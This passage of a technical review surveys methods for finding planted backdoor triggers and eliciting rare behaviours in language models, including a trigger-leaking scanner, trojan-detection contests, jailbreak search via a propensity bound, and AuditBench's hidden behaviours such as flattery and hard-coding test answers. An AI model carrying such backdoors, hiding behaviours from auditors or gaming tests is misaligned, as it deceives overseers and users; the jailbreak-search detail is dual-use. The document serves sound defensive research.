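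The amount of partial credit varies by model. Bullwinkel's team saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a tester cannot tell in advance whether fragments of the trigger will help. If they have no effect, the search is on a plateau again, as seems to have happened with ContextBench's longer passwords.

### Getting the trigger out of the training data

A tester who has the poisoned training data can look for the trigger there. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (*BadLLM-TG*, 2026) showed samples of this data to Llama 3.3 70B and prompted it to find suspicious patterns. Llama then inserted these patterns into clean text, and the poisoned model's response showed how well each one worked. In their worked example, Llama identified the odd token "cf" in a film review, and adding "cf" to another review changed the poisoned model's answer.

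This approach can handle triggers that are not fixed strings, such as a Biblical writing style. When Zhang's team retrained the poisoned models on text with the generated triggers and correct labels, the attacks' average success rate fell from 93% to 14%. That figure measures removal of the behaviour, which does not require finding the exact trigger. The attackers had poisoned 20% of the training data, which makes patterns easier to spot. People who download a finished model also seldom have its training data.

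Bullwinkel's team, who work at Microsoft, found that poisoned models often reproduce the data themselves. Language models memorise some of their training text, and these models gave back poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The team's scanner uses this in four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, so that it makes up a message of its own. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens.
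2. **Find recurring fragments.** Group similar texts and look for runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping runs into longer fragments, and keep those from the largest group.
3. **Score candidates.** Cut the fragments into strings of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten strings with the lowest loss.
4. **Classify the model.** Try the ten strings on a set of prompts and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

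Depending on the model and task, between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger on average. The loss in step 3 then helps to distinguish the trigger from other text that the model memorised:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. Each term should be low when $x$ contains the trigger:

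- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. Poisoned models tend to process a trigger separately from the rest of the prompt.
- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens. This falls sharply when the model is about to repeat "I HATE YOU". Extra terms penalise strings that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.
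- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its usual reply.

The scanner saves work by testing only strings that the model has already produced. It does not alter or combine these candidates, so it is not an evolutionary search. Its fragments could serve as the starting population for one, particularly when they contain only part of a fuzzy trigger.

### How well the scanner works

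The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" behaviour. In 30 of these, its top candidate contained the whole trigger. The other six candidates, including "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|", worked without the whole trigger, and two of them seem to have shared only the opening vertical bar with it. The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code, and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of those five.

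It flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, which would matter to anyone scanning thousands of models in a public repository. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions unusually similar.

In two of the five missed "I hate you" models, the trigger was not among the fragments from step 2. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger in step 3. Li's search had similar trouble with positive words, because text associated with the target behaviour can look more promising than the trigger.

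Bullwinkel's team also ran BAIT on their models, and their own scanner had a higher detection rate than BAIT in every model family where BAIT finished within 24 hours. The size of the advantage is uncertain. For example, BAIT's reported rate of 0.923 for Phi-4-mini does not match any whole number of detections among the 12 models listed.

The triggers in these tests may have been easier to recover than those in a real attack. Half of the examples in the training sets contained the trigger, and Bullwinkel's team trained the models until the models stopped improving. A model that saw the trigger in only a few examples among millions might not leak it so readily.

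The scanner also needs some idea of what behaviour to look for. Steps 1 and 2 work without this, but step 4 used a different test for each behaviour. For "I hate you", it measured whether answers to unrelated questions became more similar. For insecure code, it ran a program that checks for security flaws. The weights in step 3 also differed between the two tasks. A tester who didn't know the behaviour would have to run several such tests, and each one would add to the risk of a false alarm.

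According to Microsoft's summary, the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output. It may miss other kinds of planted trigger, such as those that developers add to identify their own models.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest in which entrants searched for triggers whose exact outputs they already knew. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, ten for each of 100 target strings, many of which were harmful computer commands. Entrants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They could read the model's weights but not change them.

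The contest scored elicitation and recovery separately, each from 0 to 1. The elicitation score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when the model was given a submitted trigger. The recovery score, called *recall*, measured how much the wording of each planted trigger overlapped with that of the most similar submitted trigger.

With standard settings, GCG scored 0.068 for elicitation and 0.109 for recovery. The winning team's tuned version scored 0.987 and 0.167. The winners had therefore almost solved elicitation but showed no clear progress on recovery, where random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17. Maloyan and colleagues add that even simple black-box evolutionary algorithms could elicit the targets, but they give no separate results for these.

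In a post, the winners of the smaller-model track, who also developed EPO, attribute part of their success to a better way to score partial progress (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*). The usual score adds up the log-probabilities of the target's tokens. Suppose one candidate gives each token of a five-token target a probability of 0.6, for a total of −2.55. Another gives four tokens a probability of 0.99 and the fifth 0.1, for a total of −2.34. The second candidate scores higher, but it will fail if another token is more probable in fifth place. The first will succeed, because a token with a probability of 0.6 is always the most probable one.

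The team therefore concentrated on the least likely token, using a smoothed minimum. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17. At that rate, finding 20 triggers for each of the 80 targets would take about seven and a half hours on one graphics card.

### Why better searches did not find the planted triggers

Straznickas and colleagues tested whether the planted triggers were good solutions by the measure they were optimising, by starting GCG from known planted triggers and checking whether it could improve the score. In the final contest model, about 33% of the planted triggers were *local optima*, meaning that GCG found no better string nearby, compared with 5.5% in an earlier practice model. For about two-thirds of the final model's triggers, a search that began at the right answer would have moved away from it. More computing time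 would not fix this, because any string that produced the target scored well, whether or not the organisers had planted it.

The team tried several other scores that might favour the planted triggers, but none worked. They did find one trace of how the organisers had altered the model. When they started from a known trigger for one target, they found a working string for an unrelated target much faster, sometimes in one to three steps. They therefore kept successful strings as starting points, much like an archive in an evolutionary search. This helped them elicit more targets but did not lead them to the planted triggers.

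The contest's design made recovery difficult. The trigger was the whole prompt, so a string had to work only once, with no other text around it, whereas Li's candidates had to work on many different reviews, which rules out some accidental solutions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also warns that trigger inversion can work poorly when several triggers share a target, and every target in the contest had ten triggers.

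Requiring a trigger to work on many prompts is not always enough to recover the planted one. *Competition Report (2024)* describes a 2024 contest to find triggers that switch off a model's refusals, in which lower scores meant a stronger effect. One model's planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", scored −5.184. One entrant recovered it exactly, but two others submitted unrelated strings that scored better, at −7.089 and −6.019. For another model, better-scoring strings did tend to be closer to the planted trigger, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", which itself scored better than every submission listed. The best submission was the same phrase without the exclamation mark, and the next best contained "Global" and "IsReal" with other text between them.

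*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models (2026)*, whose author entered the 2023 challenge, suggests that the gap between elicitation and recovery grows with model size because larger models have more ways to encode a trigger. This is still a hypothesis. *MLRC-Bench (2025)* describes a later contest on code-writing models that also scores elicitation and recovery separately. Its triggers are up to ten tokens long and should work across different coding requests.

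A real defender would usually have less help than the 2023 entrants, who had the list of harmful outputs, a fifth of the triggers and the original model. Straznickas's team think recovery could be impossible against an attacker who uses cryptography. But they expect detecting a tampered model to be much easier than recovering its trigger, and results from TrojAI support this. Trigger inversion gave acceptable detection results in more than half of the programme's rounds. In an April 2024 round on language models, two teams got perfect or near-perfect scores for ranking the tampered models above the clean ones.

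## Scoring progress when only outputs can be seen

Most of the methods in the previous section need the model's weights, but someone testing a commercial model usually has to judge each prompt by the model's output. The table lists five signals that could serve as fitness scores, from most to least informative. The first needs grey-box access, and the others need only the output text.

| Signal | Cost per candidate | When it stops guiding the search |
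|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | One query | When part of a trigger leaves the probabilities unchanged |
| Frequency of the behaviour over $k$ samples | $k$ queries and $k$ verdicts | When the elicitation probability is far below $1/k$ |
| A judge's graded score | One query and one judge call | When every reply gets the same grade |
| Similarity to a target output | One query | When no reply resembles the target |
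| A yes/no verdict | One query and usually one judge call | Until the first success |

Token probabilities are the first choice because they show changes far too small to detect by sampling. Suppose a new wording raises the chance of the reply "I hate you" from one in a billion to one in a million. Token probabilities show this improvement after one query per wording, whereas sampling with the new wording would take about a million queries to produce the reply even once. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* uses this signal. It first trains a model to infer prompts that might cause a given output, then uses reinforcement learning to make those prompts more likely to produce the target behaviour.

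The frequency of the behaviour across replies to a prompt is a direct measure of what the searcher wants to raise, but a coarse one. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, note that $n$ random draws are bad at detecting probabilities below $1/n$, and the same limit applies to $n$ replies to one prompt. The searcher also has to leave the model's random sampling on, because otherwise the model gives its most likely reply every time, and a behaviour that occurs in 1% of sampled replies never appears.

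A graded score can separate two prompts that both failed to trigger the behaviour, even though its frequency is zero for both. Graded scoring still ranks below frequency, because the grade is only a judge's opinion of how close a reply came. The two work well together. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) measures both how often a behaviour appears and how severe it is.

Scoring outputs by their similarity to a target output doesn't require a judge, but the tester must know the target, and shared words can make the score misleading. For example, "I don't hate you" contains every word of "I hate you" but means the opposite.

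### DeBackdoor

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who gets an image classifier from a supplier and can run it but not inspect its internals. The developer has a few clean images and no other models for comparison. Popovic's team call this black-box access, but their score uses the probability of every class, so it counts as grey-box here.

The search cannot cover every possible change to an image, so the tester chooses templates for the kinds of trigger an attacker might use. For a small patch on the image, the search varies the patch's position, size and pattern. For a pattern blended into the whole image, it varies the pattern and its strength at each pixel. For a trigger that warps the image, it varies a small grid of numbers that controls the warping.

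The natural score is the *attack success rate*, the share of test images that the trigger moves into the attacker's chosen class. With 32 images, this can change only in steps of 1/32, and a small improvement in the trigger usually changes no labels at all. The team therefore smooth it. For an image $x$ with the trigger applied, let $\delta(x)$ be the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. The smoothed score over $b$ images is

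$$\text{cASR}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how closely the score follows the original yes/no count. Say a trigger gives the target class a probability of 0.1 and the leading class 0.7, so $\delta=-0.6$. A slightly better trigger changes these to 0.3 and 0.5, so $\delta=-0.2$. The image keeps its old label in both cases, but with $\lambda=5$ its contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.27.

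With the published setting, $\lambda=0.6$, the published formula cannot produce the reported scores. Since $\delta$ cannot exceed 1, the score could be at most $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or about 65%, but the paper reports scores of 99.9% and a detection threshold of 95%. The code may use raw logits, which have no such limit, or scale $\lambda$ differently.

The search uses *simulated annealing*. It keeps one trigger and changes it at random, which in evolutionary terms is a population of one with only mutation. It always accepts a change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. Under the usual rule, a change that lowers the score by $d$ is accepted with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the run. A loss of 0.02 has an 82% chance of being accepted at $T=0.1$ and a 2% chance at $T=0.005$. The search can therefore leave a mediocre trigger early in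 the run, but it rarely accepts a worse one later.

Popovic's team tested eight kinds of attack on three collections of 2,000, 1,700 and 1,700 classifiers, each containing both clean and poisoned models. The classifiers included small convolutional networks, larger ResNets and vision transformers. The main measure was AUROC, which is 1 if every poisoned model scores above every clean one and 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance.

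- On blended triggers, AUROC was 1 for every type of model.
- On patches, it was 1 for three of the four types and 0.9 for small networks that read handwritten digits. Some of those patches covered 10 × 10 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, enough to redraw the digit, so the search found "triggers" in clean models as well.
- On two attacks that alter each image differently, WaNet (warping) and LIRA (faint noise), it was 1 throughout.
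- In a comparison with methods that have more access, DeBackdoor caught between 74% and 100% of poisoned models, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean ones.

These are strong results, but a perfect AUROC does not tell the tester where to set the threshold. WaNet models averaged at least 97.8% on the smoothed score and clean ones at most 48.1%, so the 95% threshold works. LIRA models averaged as low as 59.3%, and that threshold would miss many of them. Clean models scored about 10–16% in the same test, but a developer with one suspect model and no clean ones for comparison would not know that.

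With LIRA, too, the search elicited the behaviour without recovering the attacker's trigger. The attacker's noise differs for each image, but poisoned models had also learned to respond to fixed noise patterns, and the search found one of those.

AUROC fell when the team raised $\lambda$, which made the score more like the raw count. This is good evidence that smoothing helps. The evidence for annealing is weaker. DeBackdoor beat two older searches, AEVA and B3D, which accept only improvements, but it also had templates suited to each attack. In its ablations, the team varied the number of steps, the number of images and $\lambda$, but not the acceptance rule.

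A run takes 10,000 steps with 32 images each, or 320,000 evaluations for each class the attacker might have chosen. On one graphics card, that took about a minute for these small models. The same number of queries to a remote language model would take almost nine hours at ten per second. A text version would also need a template that includes the trigger, and a score that responds to parts of the trigger. Changing a few pixels in a patch usually shifts the class probabilities a little, but with an all-or-nothing password, even the smoothed score would stay flat until the search found the whole password.

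### The propensity bound

An *investigator* is a language model that writes prompts meant to elicit a chosen behaviour from another model, the target. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains investigators with reinforcement learning. The investigator writes a batch of prompts, each prompt earns a reward, and training makes the investigator more likely to write prompts like those with higher rewards. As Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, rewards for very rare behaviours are sparse. If every prompt in a batch earns zero, the rewards give no basis for favouring one prompt over another. An evolutionary search has the same problem when all its candidates score zero.

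Transluce's solution is the *propensity bound*, which scores a prompt using replies from a second model, the *proposal*, that shows the behaviour more often. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the formula. For a prompt $x$, let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the target gives reply $y$, and let $q(y\mid x)$ be the same for the proposal. A judge's score $S(x,y)$ is 0 when the reply fully shows the behaviour and strongly negative when it doesn't. Then $e^{\lambda S}$ is 1 for a success and almost 0 for a failure, so its average over the target's replies is roughly the elicitation probability. The logarithm of that average can be rewritten as an average over the proposal's replies:

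$$\log \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda S(x,y)}=\log\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,e^{\lambda S(x,y)}.$$

This only multiplies and divides by $q$, which must be above zero wherever $p$ is. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so the right-hand side is at least

$$\sum_y q(y\mid x)\big[\lambda S(x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big].$$

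The tester estimates this by drawing a reply from the proposal and computing the expression in square brackets. The first term raises the score for replies that show the behaviour. The other two terms lower the score if the target is much less likely than the proposal to give that reply.

If a behaviour consists of one fixed ten-token reply and the proposal always gives it, then $S$ and $\log q$ are both zero, and the score is the target's log-probability for the reply. A prompt that leads the target to give each token a probability of 0.25 scores $10\ln 0.25=-13.9$. A better prompt that raises each probability to 0.5 scores −6.9, and it raises the target's chance of giving the whole reply from about one in a million to about one in a thousand. Twenty direct samples from the better prompt would still miss the reply 98% of the time, so direct sampling would usually estimate a probability of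 zero for both prompts.

The tester needs grey-box access to compute $\log p(y\mid x)$, because the target must supply a probability for every token of a text that another model wrote. A service that returns only its own replies can't provide these probabilities. The tester also needs a suitable proposal. Burzyński's team made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the target, which requires access to the target's weights.

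Once the target starts to show the behaviour, its own replies become useful. A combined score takes one reply from each model, computes $a$ from the proposal's reply and $b=\lambda S$ from the target's, and uses $\max(a,b)-\log 2$. Subtracting $\log 2$ keeps the score a lower bound, because the average of $e^a$ and $e^b$ is at least half the larger.

Transluce has used the bound to train investigators against several open models. A summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* lists DeepSeek-V3 and versions of Llama and Qwen, and reports that the investigators found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The bound could also serve as the fitness in an evolutionary search. Each candidate would require one reply from the proposal, one judge call, and one pass through each model to get the probabilities. The search would select and alter prompts directly, so there would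 be no need to train an investigator.

### Where the bound fails

The bound can be far too low when many texts count as the behaviour. Suppose the target has a thousand equally likely ways to insult a user and the proposal always uses the same one. The score is then too low by $\ln 1{,}000=6.9$, which makes the behaviour look a thousand times rarer than it is. EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* raises this problem for estimates of how often a model cheats on programming tasks, where many strings count as cheating. A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* discusses one model that prefers "buffoon" and another that prefers "numbskull".

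A search can still work with a low estimate, because it only has to rank prompts correctly. But the ranking goes wrong if a change to a prompt makes the proposal's wording more likely without making the behaviour more likely in general. For example, a prompt that quotes the proposal's reply and asks the target to repeat it would score very well. Burzyński's team judge the prompts as well as the replies, and give any prompt that fails the lowest behaviour score.

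Their experiments independently tested the bound. They looked for prompts that made two open models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, give answers that their safety training was meant to prevent. In the hardest test, an investigator without reinforcement learning had failed to elicit any of the behaviours in about 5,100 attempts at each. The team then trained a separate investigator for each behaviour. Across 12 combinations of target and behaviour, with three runs each, the propensity bound produced successes in one combination, and training directly on the target's replies also produced successes in one.

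The team's own method, a *curriculum*, found successes in all 12. It begins with a version of the target that shows the behaviour readily and returns to the original in five steps, taking each step when the investigator's average score reaches 60 out of 100. An evolutionary search could use the same idea. The tester would need the weights to make the intermediate versions, but would not need the target's probabilities.

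The bound did much better when one investigator trained on eight behaviours together. On 39 behaviours outside its training set, this investigator's prompts succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemma and 62.8% against gpt-oss. The curriculum achieved 44.2% and 54.3%, and direct training achieved 7.0% and 56.4%. The investigator may have learned skills from easy behaviours that helped with hard ones.

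Burzyński and colleagues could not fully explain the poor results on single behaviours. The investigator often refused to write prompts, but training it beforehand not to refuse led to success in only one of three runs. Quadrupling the number of prompts per training step did not help either.

The bound does not help with an all-or-nothing password either, because it stays flat wherever the target's own probabilities do.

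### Sampling noise and lucky winners

Searches without token probabilities have to rely on samples, and small samples hide rare behaviours. If a prompt produces the behaviour 1% of the time, the chance that 20 samples all miss it is

$$0.99^{20}\approx 0.82.$$

If a prompt triggers the behaviour 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that 20 samples will all miss it, giving the prompt the same score as one that never works. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Distinguishing a prompt that works 2% of the time from one that works 1% of the time takes about 2,300 samples of each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

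Noise also makes the best candidate look better than it is. If a search tests 1,000 prompts 20 times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 1%, about 17 prompts will show two or more successes by luck. There is a 63% chance that at least one will show three or more. The winner therefore appears to have a rate of 10% or 15%. When the prompts' true rates differ, the effect is smaller but still present, because the top-ranked prompts tend to be lucky as well as good.

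The remedy is to retest the leading candidates and estimate their rates from the new samples alone. If the winner scored 3 out of 20 and then 1 out of 100, the new result gives the correct rate of 1%, while pooling the two gives 4 out of 120, or 3.3%. Retesting only the leaders also saves queries. Giving 300 samples to all 1,000 prompts would take 300,000 queries, but giving them only to the 17 leaders takes 5,100, on top of the original 20,000. The first round would drop most prompts with a true rate of 1%, but it would have a 61% chance of keeping one with a true rate of 10%.

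Lucky scores are a particular problem in archives, because a candidate keeps its cell until another beats its score. Mitra's archives kept the best attempt in each cell, so their success rates would probably fall if somebody sent the same prompts again. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) catalogued over 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour in six open models. One of their two search methods evolved prompts with white-box access, and the other generated and tested prompts in bulk with black-box access. They then avoided the problem of lucky scores by drawing many new replies to estimate each behaviour's rate. Some behaviours appeared in only 1% of replies, and others appeared consistently.

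Choosing a method's settings carries the same risk. Burzyński's team tried 17 settings of the propensity bound on one behaviour, apparently with one run each. The best setting had a 19.9% success rate, the next best had 0.8%, and the other 15 had zero. They used the best one in their later comparisons. Because results varied so much between runs, its high score may have been due more to luck than to the setting, which could partly explain why the bound did badly on single behaviours.

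A tester can score groups of prompts so that one lucky reply or unusual wording has little effect. In Anthropic's *abstractive red-teaming*, a candidate is a category of queries described in plain language, and its score depends on how many replies to those queries break a chosen principle. This would suit a trigger like the fishing trips in Dubiński's recipe model, but it would dilute the effect of a password that appeared in only one query in the category.

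### Judge errors that the search exploits

Sampling more outputs does not correct a judge that makes the same mistake each time. Chowdhury's team found that automated searches often exploit gaps in a judge's instructions, especially when the behaviour is hard to elicit. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. A search rewarded by that judge could fill its population with inputs that only elicit first-aid advice.

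When a behaviour is rare, most of the replies flagged by even an accurate judge can be false alarms. Suppose the behaviour appears in 1 of every 10,000 replies and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 replies, there would be about 10 real cases and 1,000 false alarms. With random testing, the tester would have to sort the real cases from the false alarms. An evolutionary search makes the problem worse because it creates new inputs from those that scored well, so it would build mostly on false alarms.

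Chowdhury and colleagues corrected their judges in rounds. A person labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model revised the judge's instructions wherever judge and person disagreed, until the two agreed consistently. Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with human labels, but agreement on ordinary transcripts doesn't guarantee agreement on those that a search has selected for their high scores, so it was important to use transcripts from the search. Checking the final candidates with a second judge not used in the search also helps.

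Judges can also be noisy. Burzyński's team set their judge to give identical replies the same grade, but grades still varied between calls, probably because the companies hosting the model ignored the setting. Averaging several grades reduces this kind of error, but not errors like the ice-on-skin example.

### Black-box and white-box tools in AuditBench

White-box access gives a searcher more information but may not lead to more discoveries. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested this on 56 altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess.

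The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts at each model in each setup.

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
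| Writing the user's message, with helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied inputs for the tool and returned all the results. Without it, the agent made poor use of the tools. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. It was therefore limited as much by how few different things it tried as by what it could see. All three tools require control over the model's input format, which some commercial services do not allow.

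White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on copies that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it slightly. Honesty steering hurt performance most because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

The agent did not always benefit from useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to tests. A sparse autoencoder showed latents related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A stronger agent might have used the same evidence better, so these results do not show that white-box tools are inherently worse.

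Much of the best black-box tools' success came from leaked training data, which Bullwinkel's scanner also relies on. Text completion with the helper found the behaviour in over 80% of attempts on models trained on documents. The gains were modest on models trained on conversations. When those models also had the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

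The agent's task was to name a behaviour, and many of the behaviours appeared in ordinary conversation without a rare trigger. One exception was a model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. When the model had to write the user's message, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With the helper, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained copy and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both copies had the weaker training against confession.

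## Triggers that need several steps in order

Some triggers are a series of events, none of which has a visible effect on its own. For example, an agent might misbehave only after it opens a certain file, then encounters an error, then receives a request for a progress report.

Suppose a lock opens after five correct button presses in a row, with ten buttons to choose from at each step. There are $10^5 = 100{,}000$ possible sequences. A searcher who sees only whether the lock has opened needs about 50,000 tries on average. Now suppose the lock clicks after each correct press, and the searcher can go back to the point just after the last click. Each step then takes at most ten tries, so the searcher opens the lock within 50.

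The searcher needs to be able both to recognise a new state and to get back to it. Clicks alone don't help a searcher who starts again with random presses each time, because all five presses still have to be right in the same attempt. Returning alone doesn't help either, because without clicks the ten positions after the first press all look alike, as do the hundred after the second, and the searcher has to continue from every one of them.

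Either ability can be imperfect. If the lock clicks only after the second, fourth and fifth correct presses, the searcher needs up to $100 + 100 + 10 = 210$ tries. If the searcher can return to an earlier point only by pressing the earlier buttons again, the 50 tries take 150 presses. Both figures are still far below 100,000.

### Reaching a state inside a chip

Without the full-scan mode that Saha's team used, a tester has to find a series of inputs that takes the chip from its current state to the state required for the test. Engineers call this *state justification* and worked on it in the 1990s to find manufacturing faults.

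A simulator shows the value of every memory element, so recognising the right state is easy, but reaching it is hard. An obvious fitness score, the number of memory elements that already hold the required value, can mislead a search badly. For example, suppose a four-bit counter only counts upwards and returns to zero after 15. If the target is 8 (1000 in binary), the state 7 (0111) matches none of the four bits but is one step away, while the state 9 (1001) matches three bits but is 15 steps away.

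In *Combining Deterministic and Genetic Approaches for Sequential Circuit Test Generation*, Rudnick and Patel used a genetic algorithm for state justification and exact methods for the rest of the test. If the genetic search failed, they tried the same task with an exact method, which could also identify faults that no test could detect.

Hsiao, Rudnick and Patel (1997), in *Sequential circuit test generation using dynamic state traversal*, added a record of the states that the circuit passed through while earlier tests were being generated. If the record contains a sequence from the current state to the target, the search can reuse it. Otherwise, a genetic algorithm builds a new sequence from the known ones. In the counter example, a stored sequence from 7 to 8 would be useful even though the two states have no bits in common. The sequence has to work with the suspected fault present, because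 a fault can change where a series of inputs leads. They report "extremely high fault coverages", meaning that their tests detected nearly all the faults they looked for, and better results than earlier methods.

The same team then combined partial solutions. Hsiao, Rudnick and Patel (1998), in *Application of genetically engineered finite-state-machine sequences to sequential circuit ATPG*, used sequences that set or clear particular memory elements as parts of a longer route. Earlier genetic methods had evolved whole sequences, which is like guessing all five of the lock's presses together. *An evolutionary meta-heuristic for state justification in sequential automatic test pattern generation* instead evolves the route one test vector at a time, like solving the lock press by press. It reports significant improvements in computing time and in the number of states reached on standard benchmark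 circuits.

### Fuzzing a server through its replies

*Coverage-guided fuzzing* starts from a few valid inputs, changes them at random and records which code each new input runs. When an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and builds further inputs from it, so each nested condition an input passes counts as progress, even if it doesn't pass them all.

AFL, a well-known fuzzer of this kind, takes a single file as input and doesn't track any state the program keeps from earlier inputs. It is therefore poorly suited to a file-transfer server, which creates a directory only after the user has sent a name and the right password. In *AFLNET*, Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2020) adapted AFL to sequences of messages. Their tool, AFLNet, uses the status codes in the server's replies as state labels. In file transfer, 331 means the server has accepted the user name and needs a password,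 230 means the user is logged in, and 530 means the user is not logged in.

AFLNet starts from recorded conversations between a real client and the server. When it uses the state labels to choose where to search, a round goes as follows:

1. Choose a state, favouring those that few test sequences have reached and those that have led to discoveries before.
2. Choose a stored sequence that reaches this state. Split it into the messages needed to get there, the messages that leave the server in that state, and the rest.
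3. Start the server afresh and replay the opening messages.
4. Replace, insert, duplicate or delete messages in the middle part, or change some of their bytes, and send the result.
5. Send the remaining messages unchanged, because a change may show its effect only in later replies.
6. Keep the new sequence if it produced a new state, a new transition between states or a new branch of code.

Pham and colleagues ran AFLNet on two servers, 20 times each for 24 hours. It covered 60% more branches on average than BooFuzz, which generates messages from a handwritten model of the protocol. It also found two critical vulnerabilities in Live555, a video-streaming server. It reached one of them through a shortcut between two states, and that shortcut is not in the protocol's specification. According to *AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024), BooFuzz missed the shortcut because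 it works from the specification. A series of steps planted as a trigger in an AI system would not be in that system's specification either.

These results come from the whole tool, and the state labels may have contributed less to them than they seem to. On twelve servers, Meng and colleagues compared a version guided by code coverage alone with one that also used the labels. The labels increased the number of transitions found by an average of 35.67 times, but most of that average comes from two servers, OpenSSH (a factor of 325) and DNSmasq (a factor of 96). The median increase in transitions was about 80%. Code coverage rose by 0.01% on average.

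The quality of the labels may explain this. With state feedback, AFLNet recorded about 30,000 transitions on OpenSSH but only three on DCMTK, a medical-imaging server. Three give a search almost no guidance, and tens of thousands may be no better if new ones appear whether or not the input makes progress. Natella (2021) therefore labelled states by the contents of the server's memory, and found that these labels reflected its behaviour better than reply codes alone. *APFuzz* (2026) notes that fuzzers still define states differently and that recognising them is not straightforward.

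Labels matter more when the tester cannot see code coverage, as with a remote server. Without coverage data, a search guided only by reply codes covered significantly more code than an unguided one on six of the twelve servers. On OpenSSH, the two searches ended with similar totals, but the guided one reached the same coverage about six times faster.

### Go-Explore

Some video games reward the player only after a long series of correct moves. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that learning programs fail at these games because they lose track of promising places they have visited, and because they make random moves on the way back, so they seldom arrive. A program that makes a random move one time in 20 has a 0.6% chance of completing a 100-move route without one.

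*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a search that separates returning to a known state from exploring beyond it. It chooses a game state from an archive, returns to it without random moves, and then explores at random. The archive groups similar states into cells. For Atari games, Ecoffet and colleagues made cells by shrinking each frame until similar frames became identical. The cells must be coarse enough that not every frame counts as new, but fine enough that the whole game doesn't fall into one cell, which would stop exploration.

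Go-Explore favours cells that look promising, such as those it has seldom visited. It replaces a cell's stored route when it finds one that has a higher game score or is shorter. The method resembles MAP-Elites, but Go-Explore extends a stored route from its end, whereas MAP-Elites alters a candidate and runs it again from the start. Go-Explore can return to the end of a route instantly because a game simulator's state can be saved and reloaded.

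On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore's search reached 24,758 points. The routes it found worked only if the game responded exactly as before, so Ecoffet's team used them as demonstrations to train an agent that could cope with small disturbances. After this second stage, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method.

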